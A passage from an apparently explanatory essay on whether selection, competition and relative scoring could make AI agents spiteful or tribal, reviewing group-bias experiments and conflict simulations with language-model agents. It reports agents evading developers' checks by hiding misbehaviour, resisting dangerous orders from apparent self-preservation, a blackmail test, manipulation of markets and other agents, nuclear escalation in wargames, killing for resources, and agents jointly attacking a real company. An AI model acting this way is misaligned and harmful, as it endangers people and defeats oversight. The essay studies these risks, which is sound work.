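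The comparison is incomplete because the bands fought one another and won or lost as groups, while AI companies mostly compete for customers. Their systems therefore don't succeed or fail by fighting. The race could make developers careless about a system's character, which is Hinton's main complaint, without selecting for tribalism.

Hinton came closer to describing selection for aggression in a lecture at Oxford in February 2024. According to Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, he expected that if superintelligent systems competed, the one that took the most resources would become the smartest, and the pressure to survive would make the most intelligent systems the most aggressive. An AI system that took more computers might become cleverer and could then take more still. Animals mostly lack this feedback, since a wolf doesn't become much cleverer by taking more food.

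However, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), he said in the same lecture that digital intelligence should be less susceptible to religion and wars because it is immortal and doesn't evolve. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that AI systems don't evolve now but would start to if they competed directly. Both remarks come from other people's summaries, so the details may be unreliable.

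The argument from selection doesn't require AI systems to experience anything, since a computer virus can spread without experiencing anything. So it isn't a good objection to say, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did in response to Hinton's 2026 talk, that language models are "interactive fiction", not beings.

### Blind selection and breeding

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* is the most detailed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and most dog breeds are friendly. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He argues that AI systems undergo it by counting any process in which some variants spread more than others. But his examples of it producing selfishness come from animals that nobody breeds, such as lions that kill other males' cubs.

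Selection is blind, in their sense, if nobody with foresight decides which variants get copied, and it resembles breeding if somebody does. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. On their account, AI development differs from a typical case of natural selection in at least four:

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
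|---|---|---|
| Source of differences | Random mutation and recombination | Largely designers' choices |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design |
| Where traits come from | A few parents | Any system whose ideas a company can borrow |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

The third difference weakens selection because a company can borrow one useful idea from a rival's system and leave the rest. A ruthless system that succeeded because it was fast might therefore pass on its speed without its ruthlessness.

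The fourth matters most to Boudry and Friederich. In the earlier example, people copy the agents that cut corners 10 percent more often than the others. If developers also find and discard 20 percent of those agents in every generation, their numbers relative to the others fall by 12 percent each generation (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), and they gradually disappear. Discarding any share above about 9 percent is enough to make them decline.

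Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is unhelpful, because competition largely determines what people select. He also says that an intelligent agent may understand what developers are looking for and hide it. If developers catch only 5 percent of the agents that cut corners, those agents spread again, though they now need about 104 generations to make up half of the total.

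Boudry and Friederich respond that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This seems hasty. A cuckoo's egg fools other birds without intending to. If tests remove the agents whose misbehaviour is easiest to spot, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, even if none of them planned it. Their better answer is that the deception would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Whether that could happen depends on how closely developers look.

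### Whether markets select for safety

Even if people do the selecting, competition might force them to choose dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that competitive industries can become safer. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers. Legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy after the 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Regulators helped in both industries, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail.

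The airline example has another weakness that matters more for aggression. Passengers who choose a safe airline protect themselves, but an AI agent's owner may benefit when it harms competitors, who have no say in whether the owner buys it. Customers' preferences therefore give developers a reason to build agents that are safe for customers, while protecting everyone else depends on law, reputation and the developers' own values.

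Governments have similar preferences. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language account of the paper, argues that no country wants AI that might turn on its makers, though a country may want killer robots that eliminate any target it chooses. An arms race is therefore unlikely to favour selfish machines, but armies could still breed loyal ones that attack the other side, as breeders did with fighting dogs.

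At present, AI development mostly resembles breeding, but breeders can deliberately select only for traits they notice. Darwin described a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Similarly, a firm that keeps whichever trading agent earns the most, without checking how, could end up selecting for any behavior that raises earnings, including sabotage.

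Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems ruthless if they escaped human control and competed to copy themselves. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army setting up such a contest in Robotic Park, a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners manufacture their offspring. Boudry and Friederich think very advanced systems outside human control would more plausibly plan their own development than leave it to chance. Such planning would avoid blind selection, but it would be safe only if the plans were good for people.

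The work changed both men's minds a little. Boudry now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich, who had been more worried, now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other dangers.

### How relative scores reward spite

Developers could also make AI agents aggressive by accident, through the way they score them in training. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think evolution may plausibly have given people traits such as vengefulness and spite towards out-groups, and that training could do the same to AI. They compare training, which adjusts a single system, to the growth of one organism. The choices of developers, customers and regulators then determine which systems people use and copy, a process more like evolution. Either process could favour spite if it rewarded agents for doing better than others.

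Clifton explains why. If selection keeps the agents that perform best relative to their opponents, an agent has a reason to give up some of its own score when this costs its opponents more. How strong the reason is depends on the number of agents. Suppose an act costs an agent 1 point and costs one of its rivals 3. With *N* agents in total, there are *N* − 1 rivals, so the rivals' average falls by 3/(*N* − 1). The agent's lead over that average therefore changes by

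−1 + 3/(*N* − 1).

| Number of agents | Change in the agent's lead |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.67 |
| 100 | −0.97 |

The spiteful act improves the agent's relative score when there are two or three agents, makes no difference when there are four, and lowers the score when there are more, because the agent loses ground to the rivals it didn't harm. In general, spite improves an agent's relative score if the target's loss divided by the agent's own loss is greater than the number of rivals.

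This makes two-player self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, the setting most likely to reward spite. Spite hardly matters in Go, which AlphaGo learned partly through self-play, because winning is the only thing to gain. But suppose two agents play a bargaining game in which both could do well. If developers score each agent by its lead, training will reward it for giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. Training will discourage the same act if they score each agent by its own total, because the agent only loses a point.

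A relative score rewards spite only if an agent can affect its rivals. Companies rank their models against others on public tests, for example, but one model can't normally lower another's test result.

Large markets should discourage spite for the same reason that large contests do. A firm with 99 competitors gains little by ruining one of them at its own expense, since the other 98 benefit without losing anything. There are two exceptions. One is a contest in which only first place counts. Suppose the leader among a hundred agents has 50 points, the runner-up has 49 and nobody else has more than 45. If the runner-up gives up 1 point to make the leader lose 3, it wins by 48 to 47, even though its lead over the average rival has shrunk. The other is an act that harms every rival at once. If the agent loses 1 point and each rival loses 3, the agent's lead grows by 2 however many rivals there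 are. An attack on a service that all the agent's competitors use might have this effect.

Clifton suggests that developers look for and remove training environments that reward such preferences, where they can without making their agents less competitive. Going by the arithmetic, a sensible place to start would be contests with two or three players and contests that reward only the winner.

### How far aggression can spread

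Aggression may also stop spreading once it becomes common. Hammond and colleagues point to frequency-dependent selection, in which a behaviour's success depends on how many others behave the same way. Biologists have used this idea since the 1970s to explain why animals often avoid serious fights.

For example, suppose agents meet in pairs over a prize worth 4. Two peaceful agents split it equally. An aggressive agent takes the whole prize from a peaceful one. Two aggressive agents fight, and the winner gets 4 while the loser suffers damage worth 6, so each gets −1 on average. When aggressive agents are rare, they mostly meet peaceful ones and usually get 4. As they spread, they meet each other more often. Once they make up two-thirds of the population, they do no better than the peaceful agents, and their share stops growing.

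The result changes if losing a fight does little damage. If the loser can be restored from a backup within minutes, the damage might count as only 1. Two aggressive agents can then expect 1.5 each, which is more than the zero that a peaceful agent gets against an aggressive one. Aggression is now the better choice whatever others do, so it spreads to the whole population, and every agent gets 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get if all were peaceful. Being able to restore software easily could therefore remove one of the limits on aggression found in animals, though an enemy that could also destroy the backups would bring that limit back.

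### What group aggression would add

None of this is yet coalitional aggression. A spiteful agent may harm its own teammates as readily as anyone else, and the robots in Robotic Park, as Domingos describes it, fight for themselves. Selection for group aggression also requires groups that last long enough to matter, contests between those groups, and members who gain or lose with their group. Choi and Bowles's simulation had all three, because groups fought and the winners' children replaced the losers.

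Developers could create the same conditions by scoring teams. Suppose two teams compete and each agent's score is its team's lead over the other. An agent increases the lead by 1 if it gives up 1 point so that a teammate gains 2, and by 2 if it gives up 1 point to make an opponent lose 3. Harming a teammate always reduces the lead. Training would thus reward both sacrifice for the agent's own team and hostility to the other, a combination known as parochial altruism. As with individuals, adding teams weakens the reward for hostility. With five teams, giving up 1 point to make one opponent lose 3 reduces the lead over the average rival team by 0.25. The reward for helping teammates stays the same, so a contest between many teams should favour loyalty more than hostility.

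If developers kept changing the teams, an agent couldn't learn to hate particular opponents. It might instead learn to side with whoever is on its team at the time. That tendency could be more dangerous because it could carry over to any new set of groups.

Outside training, AI systems already meet some of the conditions. Copies of a model form a lasting group, and a company keeps or retires them together. But they mostly lack a contest that groups win by attacking. A company whose agents sabotaged a competitor's would risk lawsuits and lose customers, so selection should usually favour restraint. Wars and criminal hacking are exceptions, because the people who choose the systems want successful attacks.

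Hendrycks adds the condition that selection favours a group only if it does better than some of its members would by breaking away. He therefore expects AI systems to leave people out of their groups. The same condition could equally divide AI systems from one another, if the strongest did better without the rest.

### Experiments on selection and competition

To test the argument, we need to know whether competition gives AI systems a lasting disposition or only a strategy for winning one game. Hammond and colleagues describe dispositions as something like character traits, which can affect how an agent pursues any goal. An agent with an aggressive disposition should therefore still be aggressive when the game changes.

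The most direct experiment they describe is by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had groups of language-model agents play a repeated social dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each agent can gain by not cooperating. After each generation, new agents could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups were erratic and often below 60 percent.

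The same kind of selection had different effects on different models, which suggests that the models' existing dispositions mattered more than the competition did. The agents passed on strategies, so the experiment can't show that competition gave a model a lasting disposition. It also measured cooperation, and an agent that keeps more for itself isn't necessarily willing to give up resources to harm others. The experiment tested only three models, which are now old, so we can't say how common either pattern is.

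Pricing algorithms show how much the choice of reward matters. In simulations of simple markets, algorithms that learned independently by trial and error came to collude instead of undercutting each other. Studies of German petrol stations suggest that real pricing algorithms have done the same, raising prices for motorists. In the simulations, each algorithm was rewarded for its own profit, and a price war would have reduced profits for both. If each had been rewarded for its lead over the other, they would not have had this reason to avoid a price war. The collusion still harmed customers. Here too, the algorithms had learned a profitable strategy, and nothing suggests that they had become more cooperative in general.

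Other agents have learned to harm people or agents around them without being rewarded for the harm itself. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximize its profit in a simulated market, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions. In an experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021), an agent whose interests partly conflicted with the others' learned to manipulate them through their shared communication channel. Manipulation helped these agents achieve their goals, and the results don't show that they would have continued once it stopped helping.

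Competition between groups can develop abilities. In Baker and colleagues (2019), simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools and coordinate in sophisticated ways as hiders and seekers adapted to each other. Tooby and Cosmides thought most animals lacked some of the abilities that coalitional aggression requires, including coordination. But a seeker that is good at finding hiders need not be hostile to them, and its success doesn't show whether it would act against the same agents in another game.

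In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed as open questions whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects persist after further training or in unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could test both by training two sets of teams on the same game, scoring one set by each team's own total and the other by its lead over the opposing team. The agents would then play a different game with new teammates, where only an agent's own points counted and it could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 3. If the agents trained on leads still gave up points to harm the other side but spared their new teammates, competition would have produced something like a drive for group aggression. They would only have learned how to win the first game if they stopped harming opponents as soon as it no longer helped their score.

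## Whether language-model agents take sides: the group-bias experiments

Researchers have tested whether language models with no special training in team contests favour their own side. They put models into groups, often with meaningless names such as Blue and Green, and record whom the models praise, believe or reward. Most models favour their own group at least a little. They could have a lasting preference for it, or they could be copying what they have seen its members do. If they are only copying, they would stay peaceful until someone started a fight, whereas a lasting preference could lead them to start one themselves.

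### Sentences about "us" and "them"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), an early study, used only pronouns to indicate groups. The researchers had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" or "They are". The models tended to write favourably about "us" and unfavourably about "them".

Real conversations showed the same pattern. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, Hu and colleagues examined two public collections of chats between people and models. The models' sentences about an in-group were 80 percent more likely to be positive, and their sentences about an out-group were 57 percent more likely to be negative. For the human users, the figures were 86 and 158 percent, so the models favoured in-groups about as much as people did but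 were much less negative about out-groups.

Post-training may explain some of that difference. A preprint of the study, *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), found both biases in four collections of web text commonly used for pretraining. Models also trained to follow instructions were significantly less hostile to outsiders than models that weren't, but they favoured insiders just as much. In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the published study, Savcisens (2025) likewise thinks the bias probably comes from the training data.

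But sentence-completion tests mostly show that models can imitate partisan language. To find out whether models also favor one side when they act, researchers have to give them decisions to make.

### Points, trust and wrong answers

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's experiment with the Bristol schoolboys. They put 64 agents into two groups and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The columns ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents tended to favour that recipient. They did so whether each extra point for their own side meant two points, one point or half a point fewer for the other.

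The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of people. The researchers suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly that applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a person. This norm might protect people from favouritism among AI systems, but it wouldn't protect one group of AI systems from another. The experiment also can't separate favouritism from hostility, because every column that helped one recipient took something from the other.

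*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) describes simulations in which agents had time to form relationships. Each simulation had 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon, and lasted 500 turns. An agent met another at random and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticize it, gossip or stay neutral. Each agent kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, and a compliment raised the score by 0.15.

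Lee tested six fairly small models. All six favoured their own group when the labels were visible, and none did when they were hidden. The average gap in trust between insiders and outsiders was only 0.014 to 0.100, less than the effect of a single compliment, though it was still growing when the simulations ended. Agents that could see the labels didn't criticise or gossip more often, and only changed whom they chose for each action.

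Scarcity didn't make the bias worse. When Lee limited each agent to two cooperative acts or alliance offers in every ten of its turns, the gap fell from 0.100 to 0.062 for the model Qwen3 and disappeared for OLMo. But the limit also removed some of the friendly acts that agents had used to favour their own group, so the result is weak evidence about how models would behave if two groups competed for something both needed.

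Group bias can also affect which answers a model accepts. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a persona and an exam question, then showed it conflicting answers from two other agents, one with a persona similar to its own and one without. On hard questions from MMLU-Pro, when both answers were wrong, GPT-4o chose the similar agent's answer about 4 percentage points more often than the other's if that agent's persona was only slightly closer to its own. The gap was 21 points when the difference in similarity was as large as possible. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the gap rose from zero to about 36 points.

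The gap in influence between similar and dissimilar agents shrank towards zero when Lei and colleagues hid the personas. It was also smaller when the agent heard from only one other agent. In that case, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer from a similar agent 38 percent of the time and from a dissimilar one 31 percent, so most of the influence didn't depend on similarity.

Some of the remaining bias may be a reasonable guess about competence. In one sample prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and the data scientist is more likely to be right on a technical question. A plain instruction to judge answers only by their factual correctness reduced the bias more than two longer procedures did.

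Arbitrary labels avoid this problem because they give no information about who is competent. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed each of 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They measured how often the model switched from its own answer to the wrong one. The table compares their results for Blue and Green groups with those from Abrams and colleagues' 1990 experiment on people.

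| Who gives the wrong answer | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's or person's own group | 58% | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other group | 8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The models followed their own group only slightly more than they followed unlabelled participants, whereas people followed their own group far more. The models' tendency to resist the other group was stronger. Both effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, humans were an exception to this resistance, and the models didn't resist a human majority significantly more than an unlabelled one.

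### What the label does and what history does

No agent in these experiments had to give up its own points to favour its group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested what happens when agents do have to. The study covers 15 OpenAI models, three Claude models and about 4,400 small societies.

A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent keeps a log of what it gave, what it received and which group each participant belonged to. Afterwards, each agent makes several separate decisions about dividing ten points. Chen varies, one at a time, whether the agent can see its log, whether it can see the group labels, and whether it may keep points for itself.

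Favouritism is the number of points the agent gives to a member of its own group minus the number it gives to a member of the other group. For example, suppose an agent that sees neither log nor labels gives each candidate 3 points and keeps 4. When it sees the labels, it gives 4 to the insider and 2 to the outsider. When it can also see the log, it gives them 8 and 1. Its favouritism rises from 0 to 2 and then to 7, so the label effect is 2 points and the history effect is 5.

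Chen's results for seven of the models were as follows.

| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving has a cost | History effect, giving is free | History effect, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.6 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
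| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when they could not keep any points, but their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. The wording of the task without that option seems to encourage favouritism, since it tells the agent that it will receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of decisions that gave everything to one candidate fell from more than half to a quarter. When Chen let agents keep points, such decisions disappeared. Chen attributes the favouritism to the model acting out its group membership when its choice doesn't affect what it receives.

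History mattered more when agents had to give something up to give points. In that case, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. In the free task it often added little, because agents already gave nearly all the points to their own group on the basis of the label. The effect grew with the number of rounds, though in GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after two. It also extended to strangers who had a group's label but had never taken part in the game.

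But these figures partly measure generosity. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without the log, while with it all the OpenAI models except GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 nano kept fewer than 3. An agent that keeps 8 points can't favour its own group by more than 2, however biased it is. Part of both the fall in the label effect and the rise in the history effect could therefore come from how much agents gave away rather than whom they preferred.

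### Rewriting the group's past

To find out what agents were learning from their logs, Chen replaced the real ones with invented histories. In one, each group favours itself; in another, everyone splits the points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other. In a fourth, each group favours itself, but the insider the agent must now judge has been stingy to it and the outsider has been generous. Chen then measured favouritism with the labels hidden and a penalty for giving.

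| Model | Each group favours itself | Everybody splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

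After an even-handed history, no model favoured its own group by more than 1.6 points. In all 18 models, agents that had seen their own group favour outsiders also favoured outsiders.

Live play alone can make a model look more firmly committed to fairness than it is. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 live decisions, but every copy began by splitting evenly, so each saw only even splits. After a history in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points. It was responding to other agents' behaviour. Its favouritism was 5.0 points when Chen showed it only the others' choices, and 0.2 when Chen showed it only invented past choices of its own.

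Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly refused to copy favouritism towards its own. This suggests that a model can have a lasting reluctance to take sides, though the experiment doesn't show where that reluctance came from.

In the fourth history, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest still gave more to the stingy insider. More capable models therefore seem better able to judge individual outsiders by their actions. In a conflict, this could help them distinguish an attacker from the rest of its group.

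Chen also tested whether the favouritism that persists without labels is a response to the group itself. When the candidates had new names and no labels, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had been recognizing individuals and remembering which group they belonged to.

### When the other group attacks

An outside threat had no consistent effect on favouritism across the models, although people often expect such a threat to unite a group. Chen tested this by adding five rounds in which the other group excluded the agent's group, blamed it and took its points. GPT-4o's favouritism rose by 2.4 points, and GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0.

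Many agents left their group instead when a neutral group was available. With only two groups, leaving meant joining the attackers, and almost no agent said it would leave. Chen then added a neutral third group and required agents to give up three of their ten points to switch. Every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent left, as did between 30 and 72 percent of agents on several other advanced models, including some models whose agents had all said they would stay. Most of those who left joined the neutral group. Like Fry and Söderberg's mobile foragers, they could get away from a dispute by moving.

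Astra's reaction was unusual. After an attack by the other group, it said that it identified much more strongly with its own group, and the increase was larger when the attack was more severe. This was the closest thing in the experiment to rallying against an enemy, but it affected only what Astra said and how it treated agents it already knew. Astra didn't favour members of its group whom it had never met.

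Betrayal had a stronger and more general effect. Chen had two members of the agent's own group target it while the rest went along. Agents on all 15 OpenAI models then said they identified less with their own group than with the other. Agents on 12 of those models also gave much less to members who hadn't taken part. They mostly kept the points for themselves and did not switch support to the other group.

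These experiments don't rule out that an outside attack could make agents hostile, because the agents could withhold points or leave but couldn't strike back. According to Chen, Abdurahman and colleagues (2025) reported hostility driven by threat in an earlier simulation. That simulation didn't separate the effect of labels from that of history, so agents might have reacted to the threat itself or copied hostile behaviour they had already seen.

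### Conformity or a drive

Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to their group's behaviour and had no fixed preference for the group. The invented histories are good evidence for this, because a lasting drive to favour one's own side should survive ten rounds of even-handed sharing and at least weaken the effect of seeing one's own group favour outsiders. Most of the models showed neither pattern. In the terms used earlier for what a model might inherit from human text, these models showed a readiness to take sides but not a persistent motive.

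But conformity to the log doesn't explain everything, because many models still showed a label effect of about 2 points when they had no log and giving left them with less. They may have learned from human writing that groups usually favour their own. That would also be a kind of conformity, but to the training text rather than to the other agents.

When Chen showed agents only their own past gifts, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by about 4.5 to 8 points. A tendency to repeat their own past behaviour can explain this. Agents might also favour their group to repay its members, who have been generous to them when each group favours itself, but repayment can't explain this result because those logs left out what the agents had received.

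The difference from people may also be smaller than it looks. Tajfel's schoolboys had spent years watching teams and families favour their own members, and nobody could replace those memories with even-handed ones to see whether the bias disappeared. Chen could run that test on a model. We therefore know more about the models than about the boys, but this doesn't show that the boys had a drive the models lack.

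The study has other limits. It is a preprint, most results come from four to eight societies per condition, and 15 of the 18 models come from one company. The results also depend on how the task is presented. When Chen rewrote it in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero, but on the nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings. Even displaying each agent's wealth beside its name reduced GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism from 6.7 points to 4.0.

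The experiments measure in-group favouritism well but provide little evidence about out-group hostility, because the agents only gave and kept points. This is their most important limitation for understanding conflict. An agent that gives its own side 8 points and the other side 1 hasn't destroyed anything, and it might refuse to destroy anything even if the rest of its group did.

### How copying could escalate

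Agents that conform can join a conflict simply because they see their own side attack, even if they have no liking for conflict. The first attack might come from a human order, a mistake, or one agent that attacks to achieve some other goal. If other agents copy it, each new attack gives the rest more to copy.

How much the favouritism changes over time depends on how strongly the agents copy it. Suppose a group begins with 2 points of favouritism, and in each round its members show *k* times as much as they saw in the round before.

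| Value of *k* | Favouritism after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 10, the maximum |

If a group starts with no favouritism, none develops, whatever the value of *k*. Astra came close to this in live play. The same agents could therefore form a peaceful population or a divided one, depending on how they started. Nobody has measured *k* for attacks, and it might be much lower than for sharing points, because models may have learned in post-training not to cause harm.

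Agents that start favouring their group when it requires no sacrifice might also continue when it does. In Chen's experiments after the main comparison, agents gave up nothing during the ten rounds of play but had to give something up in the decisions that followed, so the early rounds could have set the pattern for the later decisions. In a real dispute, withholding information or accusing a rival takes little sacrifice, and it might prepare a group for steps that take more.

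*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models a related process in which agents exchange opinions. An agent comes to trust those who agree with it, and it moves towards the opinions of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts. Trust and agreement therefore strengthen each other, and the population can split into two camps even if no agent cares about labels.

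Caticha and colleagues then made some of the agents biased, so that messages from their own group seemed more agreeable than they were and messages from the other group less agreeable. The camps could come to match the labels, depending on how many agents were biased and how strongly. With a very strong bias, agents trusted their own group whatever its members said. Testing agents one at a time could reveal the bias but not which of these results it would produce.

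Experiments with language models give some support to Caticha and colleagues' model. In two experiments, the language models' opinions changed in the predicted direction about 95 percent of the time, and their trust 86 percent of the time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) also found that interaction can magnify a language model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, depending on the number of agents. But distrusting someone is different from attacking them, and the agents in Caticha and colleagues' model can affect each other only by changing each other's minds.

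Conformity could also stop members from objecting. When Chen had a group member caught cheating, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models almost always paid a point to disavow it publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, far fewer did so on three of the models. On o3, the share fell to 8 percent. If agents treat an attack on outsiders in the same way, a group that excuses its first attacker may silence members who would otherwise have condemned it. (Claude Opus 5.5 didn't pay to disavow a cheater at all, so a lack of protest doesn't always mean that a model has followed its group.)

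Language-model agents seem to lack the human tendency to punish deserters from a coalition. The Turkana beat men who desert a raid, but Chen found that agents didn't punish members who left for another group. A coalition of such agents might readily copy an attack but still break up if its members could join another group.

The same tendency to copy can restore peace within a group. After members of an agent's group had betrayed it, a public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired its attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the points. GPT-5.6 Terra later favoured its group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, compared with 2.3 if nobody intervened.

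A warning from outside the group may have the opposite effect. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models adopted their own group's wrong answer 16.7 percent of the time on average across several kinds of group. When one member of the other group gave the right answer, the figure rose to 21.4 percent. A single dissenter from the model's own group made almost no difference. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, the reprimand came from everyone in the group except the offenders.

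## Whether AI agents fight: conflict simulations and the Hugging Face attack

Chen's agents couldn't strike back at an enemy, but other researchers have put language models into simulations where attacking is an option. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack a real company without being told to.

### Wargames between models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model govern eight imaginary countries. Each turn, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Their stated reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first.

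These models are long out of date, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often current ones would escalate. But the most violent of them was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training. This fits the idea that models get a readiness to escalate from human text and that post-training reduces it.

The readiness to escalate also seems easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used the same wargame and substantially reduced escalation with two simple, non-technical interventions. A strong and persistent preference for fighting would probably have been harder to reduce.

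Kenneth Payne tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the other side back down. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly.

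Payne argued in 2021 that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgment about war, "for better and for worse". The games show that models can escalate without that basis. They also suggest that the rules affect how aggressive models are, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline. A leader who is behind on the last turn has little to lose by escalating, because the game ends before the other side can retaliate.

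The obvious criticism of such games is that they prompt models to role-play. A model playing a threatened president has to predict what such a president would do, and much of the writing about nuclear crises describes leaders who refuse to back down. A wrong prediction also has no real victims. Boudry made the same objection to the test in which Claude resorted to blackmail. The objection is a good reason not to infer a motive from the games, but it is less reassuring about what models would do in government, because an official seeking advice in a real crisis would give a model much the same prompt.

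The wargames also can't show whether models form coalitions to attack, because each country has a single decision-maker.

### Killing for food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami used a simulation without presidents or missiles. Agents live on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation from the 1990s. They use up energy, gather more, and die if they run out, but Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell them to survive. They can also share energy, reproduce or attack one another.

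When food was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80 percent of cases. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed other agents for their energy. Scarcity is the best explanation for the attacks. The agents didn't belong to groups, so group hatred can't have been the motive, and an agent that needs energy has an instrumental reason to take it.

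Another of their results is harder to explain in this way. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from 100 percent to 33 percent when the route crossed a deadly poison zone. An agent that wanted only the treasure would cross if it had any chance of getting through, since refusing meant giving up that chance. The agents that refused behaved as if they minded dying. They may have picked this up from human text, or they may have been playing the part of a creature in a survival story. Either way, the same tendency made them kill when food was short and disobey a dangerous order, so it could both cause fights and prevent them.

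### How the Hugging Face attack began

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best evidence on why agents attacked it comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

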